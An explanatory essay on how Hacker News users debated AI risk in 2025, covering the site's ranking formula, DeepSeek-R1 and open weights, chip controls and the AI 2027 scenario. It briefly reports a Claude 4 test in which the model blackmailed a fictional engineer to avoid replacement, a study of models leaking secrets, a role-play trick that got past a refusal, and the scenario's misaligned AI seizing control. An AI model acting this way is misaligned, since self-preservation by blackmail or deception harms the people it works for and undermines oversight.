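# Hacker News on AI risk, January to June 2025: from DeepSeek-R1 to Claude 4

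## How Hacker News works and which threads carried the debate

Hacker News is a website where people post links, mostly about programming, science and start-ups, and argue about them in the comments. The start-up investor Y Combinator owns and funds it, and many of its readers are programmers. In the first half of 2025, its users repeatedly debated whether advanced AI is dangerous and whether the people who warn about it deserve to be believed.

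Five events contributed to the debate. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers and that anyone could download. On 10 and 11 February governments and AI companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. On 3 April a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass human ability within a few years. At the end of April OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude 4 with a long account of its safety tests, including one in which the model threatened to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced.

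A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and a model has *open weights* if anyone can download those numbers and run it. Open source is a stricter standard. The European Open Source AI Index judged DeepSeek "at best 'open weights'", since the company kept its training data and crucial parts of the training process to itself. That verdict appears in *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a discussion on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source. *Alignment* means making an AI system behave as its developers or users intend. A *system card* is a developer's published report on how it tested a model before release and the results.

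### How a link reaches the front page

A debate starts when a user submits a link with a title. Under Hacker News guidelines, the link should go to the original source and keep its original title unless that title is misleading or linkbait. The submission appears on a page of new items, where other users can upvote it, and each upvote adds roughly a point. Stories have no downvote button, so a reader who dislikes one can only ignore, hide or flag it. A story that collects points quickly enough moves to the front page, which lists thirty stories.

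How quickly is enough depends on a formula:

rank = (points − 1)^0.8 / (hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Subtracting 1 from the points means that a new submission starts from zero. Adding 2 to the hours treats every story as two hours old when it is posted, which limits the advantage of being new. Because the exponent on time is larger than the exponent on points, a story can keep collecting votes at a steady rate and still sink.

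In June 2009 the makers of Hacker News released the forum's source code with a new version of Arc, the programming language they had written it in. A blog post that month, *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009), derived the formula from that code. On 12 October 2010 n2n3, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a later version with the same exponents and a heavier penalty for "lightweight" posts. The live site may differ from both versions. The 2009 post pointed out that the site's operators can change the constants while the server is running, and the Hacker News FAQ describes the formula only in general terms, as points divided by a power of the time since submission, then adjusted for flags, moderation and several kinds of software. The formula is a fair guide to how attention moves on the site, but it is unreliable for working out the exact position of any one thread in 2025.

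A story with 200 points after 4 hours scores about 2.7, because the top of the fraction is 199^0.8, about 69, and the bottom is 6^1.8, about 25. A story with 900 points after 24 hours scores about 231 / 352, or 0.65. The newer story ranks well above the older one even though it has less than a quarter of the points.

The DeepSeek-R1 launch thread shows the same thing with real figures. The user meetpateltech submitted it, and a stored copy shows 567 points after 5 hours, for a score of about 4.8. The thread eventually reached 1,843 points. Even if all of them had arrived within the first day, its score at hour 24 would have been only about 1.2, and a two-hour-old story with 29 points would have ranked above it. Even a huge thread is in front of general readers for only about a day, so a careful reply posted on day three has a much smaller audience.

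### What pushes a story down

Votes and time are the predictable part. The penalties matter a great deal too, and readers cannot see them.

The best measurement of these penalties is more than a decade old. Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, collected the top 60 stories every minute for several days, calculated each story's score from the published formula, and looked for stories that ranked lower than their scores predicted. One *New York Times* article had a raw score of about 1.65 but ranked between stories with scores of 1.41 and 0.79, so a penalty had multiplied its score by between 0.47 and 0.85. By this method Shirriff estimated that about 20% of front-page stories and 38% of second-page stories carried a penalty. Most of the others ranked where the formula predicted, which is good evidence that the published code was close to what the site ran in 2013. The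 method could not separate moderators' decisions from the effect of users' flags, and the estimates were noisy. Some of the rules have since changed, and the site has dropped an automatic penalty that Shirriff found on titles containing "NSA".

Of these penalties, the one for overheated discussions bears most directly on arguments about AI risk. In the 2009 code, if a story had more than 20 comments and more comments than points, its score was multiplied by the square of the ratio of points to comments. Shirriff found that the live site applied the penalty starting at 40 comments, and suspected that it cubed the ratio instead of squaring it. One story about Chromebooks fell from 5th place to 22nd as soon as it reached 40 comments.

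In 2025, *On DeepSeek and export controls*, a thread about an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ended with 150 points and 184 comments. If the old rule still applied, those totals would have cut its score to about two-thirds, or to roughly half with the cube. *AI 2027*, with 949 points and 621 comments, would not have been penalized. These estimates are rough because the software uses the running counts, and the stored copies mostly preserve late ones. But the FAQ still lists software that demotes overheated discussions, so posts that many people want to argue with and few want to endorse, including quite a lot of writing about AI risk, lose their audience early.

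Users can also push a story down by flagging it. The moderator dang explained in a comment from about 2016 that anyone with at least 31 karma (roughly, upvotes received minus downvotes) can flag a story, that each flag makes it more likely to fall, and that enough flags kill it. A dead story takes no new comments and is hidden from everyone except users who have chosen to see dead stories. Other users can then vouch for it, and enough vouches bring it back. According to Y Combinator's *An Update on Hacker News*, moderators review flags and take the privilege away from people who misuse it, to discourage flagging as a form of disagreement.

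Moderators also step in directly. They told DeVault (2017, *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship*) that they lower the rank of "unsubstantive, baity or sensational" submissions, bury duplicates, kill spam, and delete a post only at its author's request. A story can lose rank for several reasons at once. In *How Hacker News stays interesting*, Fisher (2019) describes how his post about conspiracy theories in his family held the top spot for about an hour, then dropped to 26th. When he asked why, the moderators cited a penalty from one of them, the overheated-discussion detector, and flags. Fisher came to think this was a good thing. Someone looking only at the ranking would have mistaken the drop for a loss of interest among readers.

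Y Combinator, which owns Hacker News, invests in AI companies, and Sam Altman ran it before he became OpenAI's full-time chief executive. According to the FAQ, the Hacker News team is editorially independent and moderates less when a story is about Y Combinator or one of its start-ups. Outsiders have no good way to check this because the site keeps its penalties private.

### Inside a thread

Hacker News ranks comments with the same basic formula as stories, so newer and better-liked comments rise. The 2009 code applied none of the story penalties to comments. Users above a karma threshold can downvote comments, except direct replies to their own, and the text of a downvoted comment fades. Replies sit beneath the comment they answer and move with it, so their position depends partly on which comment that is. In the DeepSeek-R1 thread, for example, a brief exchange about dystopia sits under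 a remark on how small DeepSeek's budget was.

Users submit big news several times within minutes. Moderators bury most of the duplicates and often move comments from one thread to another to keep the discussion in one place. They also detach digressions. A thread's comment count therefore partly reflects moderators' decisions, and comments may have been moved between two threads on the same event before anyone saved a copy.

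Under the civility guidelines as worded in May 2026, which may differ slightly from the 2025 version, users should be kind, avoid sneering and shallow dismissals, and respond to the "strongest plausible interpretation" of what someone has written. They should not speculate that other commenters are shills or paid agents. The rules do allow users to call a company's safety warnings a sales pitch, and many did in the 2025 threads. Most political stories are off-topic unless they show "some interesting new phenomenon", so a story about a new model is more likely to be on-topic than one about a summit communiqué.

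### The main threads

The point totals for the company announcements come from *Anthropic on HN* and *OpenAI on HN*, two lists on Plushcap, a site that tracks how companies' posts fare on Hacker News. Most of the dashes are there because Plushcap leaves its comment column blank. The figures for *AI 2027* come from a stored copy of the thread that the user Tenoke opened on the day of publication. The count of 187 comments on the system card comes from a moderator.

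| Thread | Date in 2025 | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January | 1,843 | 116 in an early copy |
| On DeepSeek and export controls | January | 150 | 184 |
| AI 2027 | 3 April | 949 | 621 |
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | 30 April | 557 | – |
| Claude 4 | 22 May | 2,013 | – |
| News story on Claude's blackmail test | May | 124 | – |
| Claude 4 System Card | May | – | 187 |
| Agentic Misalignment | 21 June | 101 | – |

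The figure of 116 for DeepSeek-R1 comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a stored copy of the launch thread that was almost certainly saved in the first hours. *AI 2027* drew 621 comments with about half as many points. A stored copy shows a thread only as it was when saved, so its counts are best read as minimums.

Products received far more points than warnings. Claude 4 got about twenty times as many as *Agentic Misalignment*, the study Anthropic published a month later on models that blackmail and leak secrets in simulated companies. But readers did have some interest in safety research. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reached 420 points on the day *AI 2027* appeared, and its *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* had passed 1,000 a week earlier.

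The 2,013 points for Claude 4 also don't measure interest in its risks. In the copy of the thread on frontpage, an alternative reader for the site, the discussion opens with coding benchmarks, prices and how to install a code editor extension. Much of the early discussion in the DeepSeek-R1 thread was about whether the model could write a joke about a pelican and a walrus. In both threads, the people discussing risk were a minority among customers. The smaller threads on *AI 2027* and *On DeepSeek and export controls* are more useful per comment because people came to them to argue about AI's future.

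An upvote on a story is weak evidence of agreement. Under the guidelines, people are supposed to vote for what they find interesting, and a reader can find a scenario interesting but wrong. The evidence is weaker still for comments, because Hacker News shows a comment's score only to the person who wrote it. A saved thread preserves the order of comments, but that order depends on age as well as votes. In the saved copy of the *AI 2027* thread, for example, the comment at the top of the second page is from 3 April, by the user infecto, who "could not get through the entire thing". Its position doesn't show how many votes it received.

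Most readers also never comment, and those with strong feelings are presumably more likely to. A few users comment often. On the second page of the *AI 2027* thread alone, arduanika appears at least five times, always on the attack, so the thread's 621 comments came from considerably fewer than 621 people. The threads are good evidence that an argument was circulating by a given date and of how its opponents answered it, but they can't be used to work out what percentage of programmers believed it.

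Hacker News closes a thread to new comments after two weeks, so a user who dismissed a forecast in April 2025 could not return to the same thread a year later to admit being wrong or claim to have been right.

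## DeepSeek-R1, the Paris summit, and the arguments over open weights and a race with China

Most people who opened the launch thread on 20 January wanted to try the model. Few could run the full version of R1, which needs around a terabyte of graphics memory unless heavily compressed. But DeepSeek had also released six smaller models, which it made by further training open models from Meta and Alibaba on reasoning generated by R1. This is called *distillation*, and the smallest of these models run on an ordinary laptop. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the user simonw ran an 8.54-gigabyte file to get the pelican and walrus joke. simonw reported that the joke was rubbish but the reasoning above it was fascinating.

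R1 showed users all of its reasoning, while OpenAI's rival model, o1, showed only a summary. People enjoyed reading R1's reasoning. Byteknight asked a small version how many r's there are in "strawberry" and watched it correctly count three, then conclude after more reasoning that there were two. Msoad asked for five odd numbers spelled without the letter e. R1 took 84 seconds to work out that there are none, and o1 Pro took 5 minutes and 42 seconds.

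Visible reasoning also matters for safety, because a person can check it for signs of trouble if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Laweijfmvo asked why anyone should believe the "thinking" was more than an imitation of how a person would explain coming up with a joke. Anthropic addressed a similar doubt that April in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*.

Users also liked the licence. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. It also explicitly allowed people to train other models on R1's output. Jerpint read this as an attempt to undercut companies that keep their models closed. Ozgune, who had been testing reasoning models, expected that many more people could now evaluate one.

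Danger came up mostly in jokes. Wat10000 wrote that humour this bad might be how AI ends up killing everyone to make more paperclips, a reference to a thought experiment about an AI that sacrifices everything else to a trivial goal. Kbr- imagined Skynet, the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, sending a killer robot that muddles its orders because it reasons like R1. Pixl97 wrote an inner monologue in which o1 plots murder for a minute before answering "Hello".

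The serious worries were about data and censorship. Korginator quoted terms of service that gave DeepSeek a perpetual licence to whatever users uploaded. Yehosef called the open model "just the bait" and thought its real purpose was to get people to type secrets into DeepSeek's website. Cols asked the hosted version about Tiananmen Square and got a refusal, then asked about the Uyghurs and got the Chinese government's position.

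The closest thing to an argument about AI itself took up four short comments. Jstummbillig had written that software has no moat, meaning no lasting barrier against competitors, and that this was fantastic for the world. HeatrayEnjoyer wasn't sure about "fantastic", since the downsides start at a dystopia worse than *1984* "and get worse from there". Rtsil replied that such a dystopia would be far more likely if one company had a moat large enough to control every language model. CuriouslyC expected it to come from a one-party government entangled with a tech oligarchy, "not from really slick AI models", and rvnx predicted that World War III would come first.

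### The case against open weights and the case for them

HeatrayEnjoyer didn't explain how free models lead to a dystopia, but people who oppose releasing powerful weights usually have a mechanism in mind, which starts with who controls the hardware. A company that keeps its weights private handles every request on its own servers, so it can watch for someone trying to design a pathogen and cut off their access. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a 2026 essay on biosecurity, contrasts this with released weights, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own hardware with no central monitoring. Anyone with a copy can also train out the refusals that the developer trained in, and nobody can recall the file if a dangerous use turns up later.

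People were discussing this concern when R1 came out. ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, interviewed Amodei soon afterwards, and one topic was that DeepSeek would generate information about bioweapons. But nobody made the argument in the saved comments from the launch thread.

Elsewhere on the site, users knew that refusals were easy to remove, and some saw this as an advantage. One person running a distilled model at home asked about the Tiananmen Square massacre and was refused, then got an answer by asking for it in the voice of an Oxford student of international relations. Another user suggested that people online would work together to build a ChatGPT willing to explain how to make methamphetamine if they had what they needed. On this view, any refusal is censorship, whoever put it there. When someone wrote that Chinese models are censored while Western ones are "aligned",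 a reply asked who had chosen what they were aligned to, and whether anybody had voted for those people. That is a fair question, but the reply did not address the difficulty that a method for removing a refusal about Tiananmen may well work on a refusal about nerve gas.

Rtsil had already made one of the two arguments for open weights, that if anyone can run a good model, no company or government can decide alone who gets one. The other is that people can inspect the model themselves. Simonw told people worried about Chinese spying to run it on their own hardware and watch the network traffic, which settles the privacy question about as well as anything could. Outside researchers can also experiment on downloaded weights in ways that a company's website doesn't allow, so even some people who fear losing control of AI see a benefit in open releases.

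*Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) weighs the danger from criminals separately from the danger of superintelligence. It argues that if criminals use open models for hacking, people will see the damage, and governments can ban the models then, or defenders with their own AI may cope. But a hostile superintelligence would be clever enough to hide its intentions until it could win, so waiting for evidence would be foolish. The argument about criminals is less reassuring than it sounds, because a ban doesn't remove existing copies. Still, the distinction explains how someone could take extinction seriously and not worry much about R1, which was nowhere near superintelligent.

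### Whether R1 is open source

In a late January thread about DeepSeek's openness, users argued at length over whether R1 should be called open source. One side compared the weights to a compiled program, a file that runs but that people can't read. They said the real source was the training data and code, which DeepSeek had not released.

The other side pointed to the Open Source Definition, which requires source code to be in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. Hardly anybody can afford to retrain a model like R1 from scratch, so people who want to change one adjust its existing weights, using much the same process that produced them. The weights are therefore arguably the preferred form. An opponent replied that by this reasoning a closed program would count as open source if it had an interface for other programs to use. DeepSeek also faced a practical obstacle to publishing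 its training data, which very likely included copyrighted work it could not release.

DeepSeek had made R1 much easier to use, for good or ill, than to audit, which matters more to the debate about risk than the definitions do. One commenter in that thread pointed out that without the training data, nobody can tell whether the developer has deliberately trained the model to misbehave. Simonw's traffic test would catch a model server that sends data to China, but not a model that writes slightly insecure code for certain customers.

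### Amodei's case for chip controls

By the end of January, R1 had helped cut the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, by about 17%. On 29 January, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that American limits on selling advanced chips to China now mattered more, and that a Chinese company's apparent success on a small budget did not mean they had failed.

He began with cost. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computing, and Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek gave a figure of about $6 million for V3, the model underneath R1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained seven to ten months earlier, had cost a few tens of millions. Ordinary progress over that time would make a model three to four times cheaper. Amodei also judged V3 to be worse than the leading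 American models, by about a factor of two in training cost. So the saving to expect from the normal trend was about

4 × 2 = 8

Eight times $6 million is $48 million, so V3 beat the trend only if Sonnet cost more than that. Amodei would not give Sonnet's exact cost, and the factor of two was his own estimate of how far a competitor's model fell short. His conclusion is plausible, but outsiders could not check it.

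He then argued that cheaper training does not lead companies to buy fewer chips, because a smarter model is worth so much that they spend the savings on training a bigger one. If that continues, AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and Amodei thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, it could put more of its talent and money into military uses and perhaps take a commanding lead. If China did not have them, the United States and its allies would be ahead for a while, and that lead might last because AI can help build better AI.

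Amodei thought DeepSeek's own chips did not disprove this. According to press reports, the company had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. Washington had banned some types from the start and others only in October 2023. The rest were still legal, though Amodei wanted them banned too. He argued that a buyer can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

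### The replies

In the thread about the essay, snake_doc argued that the controls push Chinese engineers towards efficiency. Others had already made similar points in the launch thread, where sschueller expected the latest chip restrictions to backfire and ein0p marvelled at what China was doing with a small fraction of the American companies' computing power. There is some evidence for snake_doc's argument. DeepSeek wrote unusually low-level code to move data between its chips, which commenters elsewhere read as a way around the slow connections on the H800, a chip Nvidia was allowed to sell to China for a time.

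Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations, since the company was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals. His better answer is that efficiency lets each chip do more but doesn't remove the advantage of having more chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so American laboratories could copy them, and if both sides use the same methods, the side with ten times as many chips still has ten times as much effective computing power. Snake_doc's point would hold only if scarcity kept producing methods that the side with more chips couldn't or didn't copy.

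GoatInGrey and dtquad were among those who defended Amodei in the thread. The strongest argument for their side is that the controls are meant to block access to millions of chips, so a company doing well with 50,000 is poor evidence that the controls have failed.

Rcarmo and pavl- thought the essay protected Anthropic's market. This is the *self-interest objection*, that a company's warnings about AI serve to sell its products, attract funding or shut out rivals. Anthropic has a plain interest here, because it competes with DeepSeek and the controls make DeepSeek's work harder. Amodei had called for stronger controls a few weeks before R1 appeared, so he didn't invent the position in response to it, though Anthropic had Chinese competitors then too. His motive matters mainly for claims that readers must take on trust, such as what Sonnet cost, and not for whether $10 billion of chips is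 hard to smuggle, which readers can judge for themselves.

Jonathanstrange expected China to make its own chips. Amodei had written in a footnote that Chinese chips would not compete with American ones "any time soon". Huawei's best were substantially less capable than Nvidia's, and China might not be able to make enough of them. Both could be right, because they may have had different periods in mind. If extremely powerful AI comes by 2027, holding China back for three years could decide who gets it first. If it comes in 2040, three years will hardly matter, and the controls will have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market in the meantime.

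So nearly everything depends on the forecast, and gadtfly complained that nobody was discussing it. The head of a leading AI company had written that machines would probably surpass almost all people at almost everything within three years, and the commenters were arguing about trade policy. Gadtfly had a point, since anyone who thinks the date absurd should also reject most of the case for urgency, and DeepSeek's prices are a lesser worry for those who believe it.

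Highfrequency objected that talk of a race is self-fulfilling. An official in Beijing who read that America hoped for a "commanding and long-lasting lead" would have good reason to hurry, and Chinese haste would then justify more American haste. Amodei tried to soften the talk of a race by writing that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries and did not want to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI. But he did not discuss how a race affects caution on either side, or how the leader would use its lead to make AI safer, which are the questions a worried reader would most want answered. A race of this kind is also central to *AI 2027*, which came out two months later.

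### The Paris summit

In February the argument moved to the Paris summit. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, 61 countries, including France, India, Japan and China, signed the closing statement. DW (2025) quoted the statement's call for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

The United States and Britain seem to have had nearly opposite reasons for not signing. A spokesman for the British prime minister, quoted in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions of national security. Mowshowitz thought that was the right reason to refuse. According to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, the spokesman also claimed not to know the American position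 and noted that Britain had backed two other summit initiatives, on sustainable AI and on cybersecurity. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* instead suggests that the British refusal reflected a mixture of alignment with Washington and an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

The United States did not immediately explain its refusal, but a speech by Vice President JD Vance had made the new direction obvious. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) quoted him telling the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported his warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. Vance also warned against working with China. His position on China was close to Amodei's, but Amodei thought beating China and guarding against AI's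 dangers belonged together, while Vance had set the dangers aside.

Anthropic's *Statement from Dario Amodei on the Paris AI Action Summit* got 7 points on Hacker News by Plushcap's count, compared with 150 for Amodei's essay on chips. In the statement, Anthropic asked for more urgency about keeping democracies ahead, the risks of AI, and the coming economic upheaval. It also predicted that very powerful AI would arrive possibly in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030, a wider margin than in the earlier forecast.

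How Hacker News users argued about the Paris summit is unknown. Searches for a discussion under the headline "US and UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at summit", and for threads on Vance's speech and Amodei's statement, found none that would open.

### How far open models trail in late 2026

In the launch thread, wrasee claimed that models like DeepSeek's always appear 6 to 12 months after the originals. Amodei's estimate of seven to ten months fell inside that range. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Wrasee was right that open models would keep following, but the best one is now closer than wrasee claimed.

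This fits badly with one of Amodei's predictions. He described January 2025 as a brief "crossover point" at which several companies could make good reasoning models, because the method was new and still cheap, and he expected it to end rapidly as companies spent more. Nearly two years later, a Chinese company is still only a few months behind. That doesn't show the chip controls failed. Benchmarks can overstate a model's ability, as noodletheworld and others warned on the day R1 came out, and the comparison leaves out unreleased models. A country short of chips might also match its rival's best model but be unable to run nearly as many copies, which could matter more in a war.

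For the argument about misuse, the most relevant gap between open and closed models is in hacking. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Defenders therefore have about half a year after a closed model gains a new ability to attack computer systems before anyone can download a model with a similar ability and use it without monitoring.

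On the day of Amodei's essay, one user warned that panic over DeepSeek could lead Washington to impose protectionist bans on releasing large open models. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, as AsiaOne (2026) reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Another commenter in January 2025 thought Chinese companies could enter foreign markets only by giving their models away. The draft would still allow them to do this, but they would need a licence for the listed technologies.

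## The AI 2027 thread and the dispute over forecasts

In January, gadtfly complained that nobody was discussing Amodei's forecast of superhuman AI within three years. In April, Tenoke submitted *AI 2027*, which makes a similar forecast, and users discussed it in a thread of its own. The scenario is by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI; Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher; Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student; and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the others' material to make it more readable. Their organisation is the AI Futures Project.

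### What happens in the scenario

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI agents that are especially good at helping with AI research. In early 2026, they help OpenBrain make progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. This multiplier rises to 2 and then reaches 3 in January 2027. China steals the best model a month later. During 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task.

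The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues with an AI that doesn't share human goals, and humanity loses control and is wiped out. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to models that reason in readable English, and humans stay in control. The authors wrote the race ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Zvitiate found it hard to take seriously a story in which humanity's survival depends on whether a company listens to safety researchers for a few months.

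### The story and the forecasts behind it

AI 2027 came with research supplements on when AI would automate coding, how fast it would progress after that and what goals the systems might have. Ddp26 complained that many commenters were reacting only to the story. When ikerino called the pace unreasonably fast, ddp26 replied that the supplements gave ranges of dates, and that the research was consistent with a similar story taking eight to ten years instead of two.

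The authors' central estimates were later than the title suggests. Randaly (2025), in *Comments on "AI 2027"*, listed their median dates for a superhuman coder as 2028, 2030 or 2033. In a note added to the site in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 was their most likely year. The most likely year can come well before the median if the forecast has a long tail. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spreads the rest over later years, has 2027 as the most likely year but a median no earlier than 2030.

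In a May thread, saved on frontpage, about AI critic Gary Marcus's reply to the scenario, Aurornis quoted Alexander's explanation for keeping the date. Alexander said that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 while they were writing, but that 2027 was still his most likely year and the date "would be annoying to change". Aurornis took this as a sign of how seriously to take the exercise, and contrasted it with the scenario's phrase "roughly our median guess". That phrase comes just before a remark that the change could go about five times slower or faster, so it probably refers to the speed of events in 2027, not their date. Still, few readers would have guessed from the title *AI 2027* that most of its authors expected the big events later.

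In June, titotal attacked the supplements in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which went through the equations behind the dates. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and promised changes. In a thread about the critique, also on frontpage, Mlsu joked that his niece had grown from 3 kg to 8.9 kg in a year and at that rate would outweigh the moon in about 50 years. Workaccount2 answered that we know how humans grow, and that AI is more like an alien blob that has tripled in weight and keeps eating. That is a good reply to anyone certain that growth will stop soon, but it gives no reason to trust a particular curve. Sweezyjeezy said that a model is poor if it gives no weight at all to a plateau, which seems about right.

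In a second June thread, on frontpage, Gensym complained that the authors presented science fiction as a rigorous prediction and then retreated to "it's just a story" when challenged. Tux3 thought the reverse was true, that the authors retreat from the story to the research. Shaldengeki pointed out that they had written the story before building the timelines model, and quoted Lifland's denial that they had ever claimed "straightforward, strongly empirically validated extrapolations". A staff member at the organisation that designed the website described the models as a check that the authors' views weren't obviously unreasonable. That is a sensible use for a model, but it gives much weaker support than many readers would expect from a site full of charts. It also makes ddp26's complaint less damaging to the people who had only read the story.

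### Diminishing returns

In the April thread, PollardsRho made the most careful argument against the scenario's pace. Reasoning models gave better results by using more computing power, PollardsRho wrote, and if quality rises with the logarithm of resources, as Sam Altman had reportedly acknowledged, each further gain needs exponentially more of them. GPT-4.5 seemed to have cost a great deal for a small improvement over GPT-4. PollardsRho also compared AI to cars, which have become far more efficient in 50 years without leading anyone to conclude that they will soon run without fuel.

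Lumenwrites, arguing with other sceptics, asked why progress would stop now. Lumenwrites thought rising computing costs might slow it somewhat, but only if algorithms, chips and investment all stopped improving as well.

These positions are more compatible than they look. Suppose each equal gain takes ten times as much computing as the last, and the cost of a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei had guessed. A fixed budget then buys one gain every

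log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.66 years

or about 20 months. If the budget also grows 2.5-fold a year, the combined improvement is 4 × 2.5 = 10, and a gain arrives every year. So exponentially rising costs can produce steady progress for as long as the other trends hold.

The intelligence explosion in AI 2027, however, depends on AI speeding up the search for better algorithms, not just on steady progress. If AI makes costs fall at 1.5 times the usual rate, the 20 months become 13, and at three times the rate they become less than 7. PollardsRho's comment doesn't address this feedback, which is the main reason the scenario departs from the old trend.

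AI 2027 allows for diminishing returns. In its example, a multiplier of 100 turns a yearly halving of costs into a halving every 3.65 days, but if human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AI runs out after 18 to 37 days. The dispute therefore depends on how much room for improvement is left above human level, which nobody in the thread had a way to measure.

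Others expected a shortage of something besides computing. Siliconc0w didn't think anyone could build enough power plants by 2027. In the May thread, api asked where the training data to go beyond human ability would come from, since learning needs contact with the world. Tux3 replied that programs became superhuman at Go by playing against themselves, and that coding also lets a model try things and see whether they work. Mrandish objected that reality lacks Go's clear rules. The scenario starts with coding, where tux3's argument is strongest, but it also needs AI to develop good judgment about which experiments to run, which is much harder to score automatically.

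### What programmers saw at work

Many commenters judged the forecast by their recent experience with AI tools. Ahofmann, who writes ordinary business software in PHP, had feared for their job when GPT-4 came out but no longer did. They said that fixing AI-written code often took longer than writing the code by hand, and that a colleague had just submitted 50 lines of it for something that needed a single page element. Ahofmann thought models would need to be perhaps a hundred or even ten thousand times faster to understand how a new feature should fit into existing software, and that this might be affordable in five or eight years, "but not two".

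Kody also complained of spending more and more time repairing AI-written code that senior engineers had approved, and found Claude only marginally more impressive than ChatGPT had been a few years earlier. Senordevnyc pointed out that GPT-4 was only two years old, so "a few years" meant GPT-3.5, and thought the improvement since then was far more than marginal.

Lumenwrites used the same kind of tools and estimated that they were close to automating 60 to 80% of the work a web developer would have done by hand two years before. Kody and lumenwrites may both have described their jobs accurately, because Kody was cleaning up after colleagues who trusted the tools too much, while lumenwrites was choosing which tasks to hand over. But only lumenwrites systematically compared the tools with older ones, and the rate of change matters more for a forecast than how annoying the current version is.

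One exchange got closer to what happened next. A student, amarcheschi, had needed four or five attempts to get a chart out of Claude and Gemini. Hiq asked how hard it would be to automate those attempts. Henryjcee thought it must be very hard, since nobody was any closer to it than when ChatGPT launched. Hiq answered that a model doesn't need a perfect check on its work, because code that runs and passes the existing tests is already likely to be useful.

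### Who gets to make forecasts

Superconduct123 asked why the biggest AI predictions always come from people who aren't deep in the technology. AlphaAndOmega0 listed the AI 2027 team's qualifications, including Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI and Lifland's first place in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND. Superconduct123 replied that they had meant people who build models or products, "not all these soft roles". Bjorkbat added that so-called superforecasters are good at predicting the next two years but no better than anyone else beyond that.

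Kokotajlo's forecasting record is better evidence than his CV. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*. It anticipated models that reason in steps, the use of more computing power when a model answers, $100 million training runs and American chip controls. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander admits some misses. The chip controls came in 2022 instead of 2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the expected rise in AI propaganda mostly didn't happen. Commenters found other errors, such as a prediction that training a model would take a year.

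This is an impressive record for one forecast, especially since two of the misses were events that came sooner than Kokotajlo expected. It supports the first half of *AI 2027* more than the second, because the 2021 forecast mostly continued existing trends, as *AI 2027* does until the end of 2026. After that, *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research, which Kokotajlo had not tried to forecast before and regarded as more speculative.

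### China, and whether anyone could stop

Porphyra thought the scenario "very sinophobic", because in it China keeps falling behind unless it steals. MugaSofer replied that the authors had based their Chinese company on DeepSeek, whose work they call very impressive, and blamed its lag on a shortage of chips. Clayhacks didn't see why the shortage would last, given China's heavy investment in its own chips. So far the scenario has been a little too pessimistic about China. It puts the leading Chinese company about six months behind in mid-2026, and the best Chinese open model is now about three months behind the best public ones, though the scenario's gap counts models OpenBrain hasn't released.

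Aoanevdus defended the scenario as an argument aimed at people who say America must hurry to beat China, a claim that people worried about AI safety constantly hear. In the story, slowing down to fix alignment helps America win. Aoanevdus added that someone in China could tell the same story with the countries reversed.

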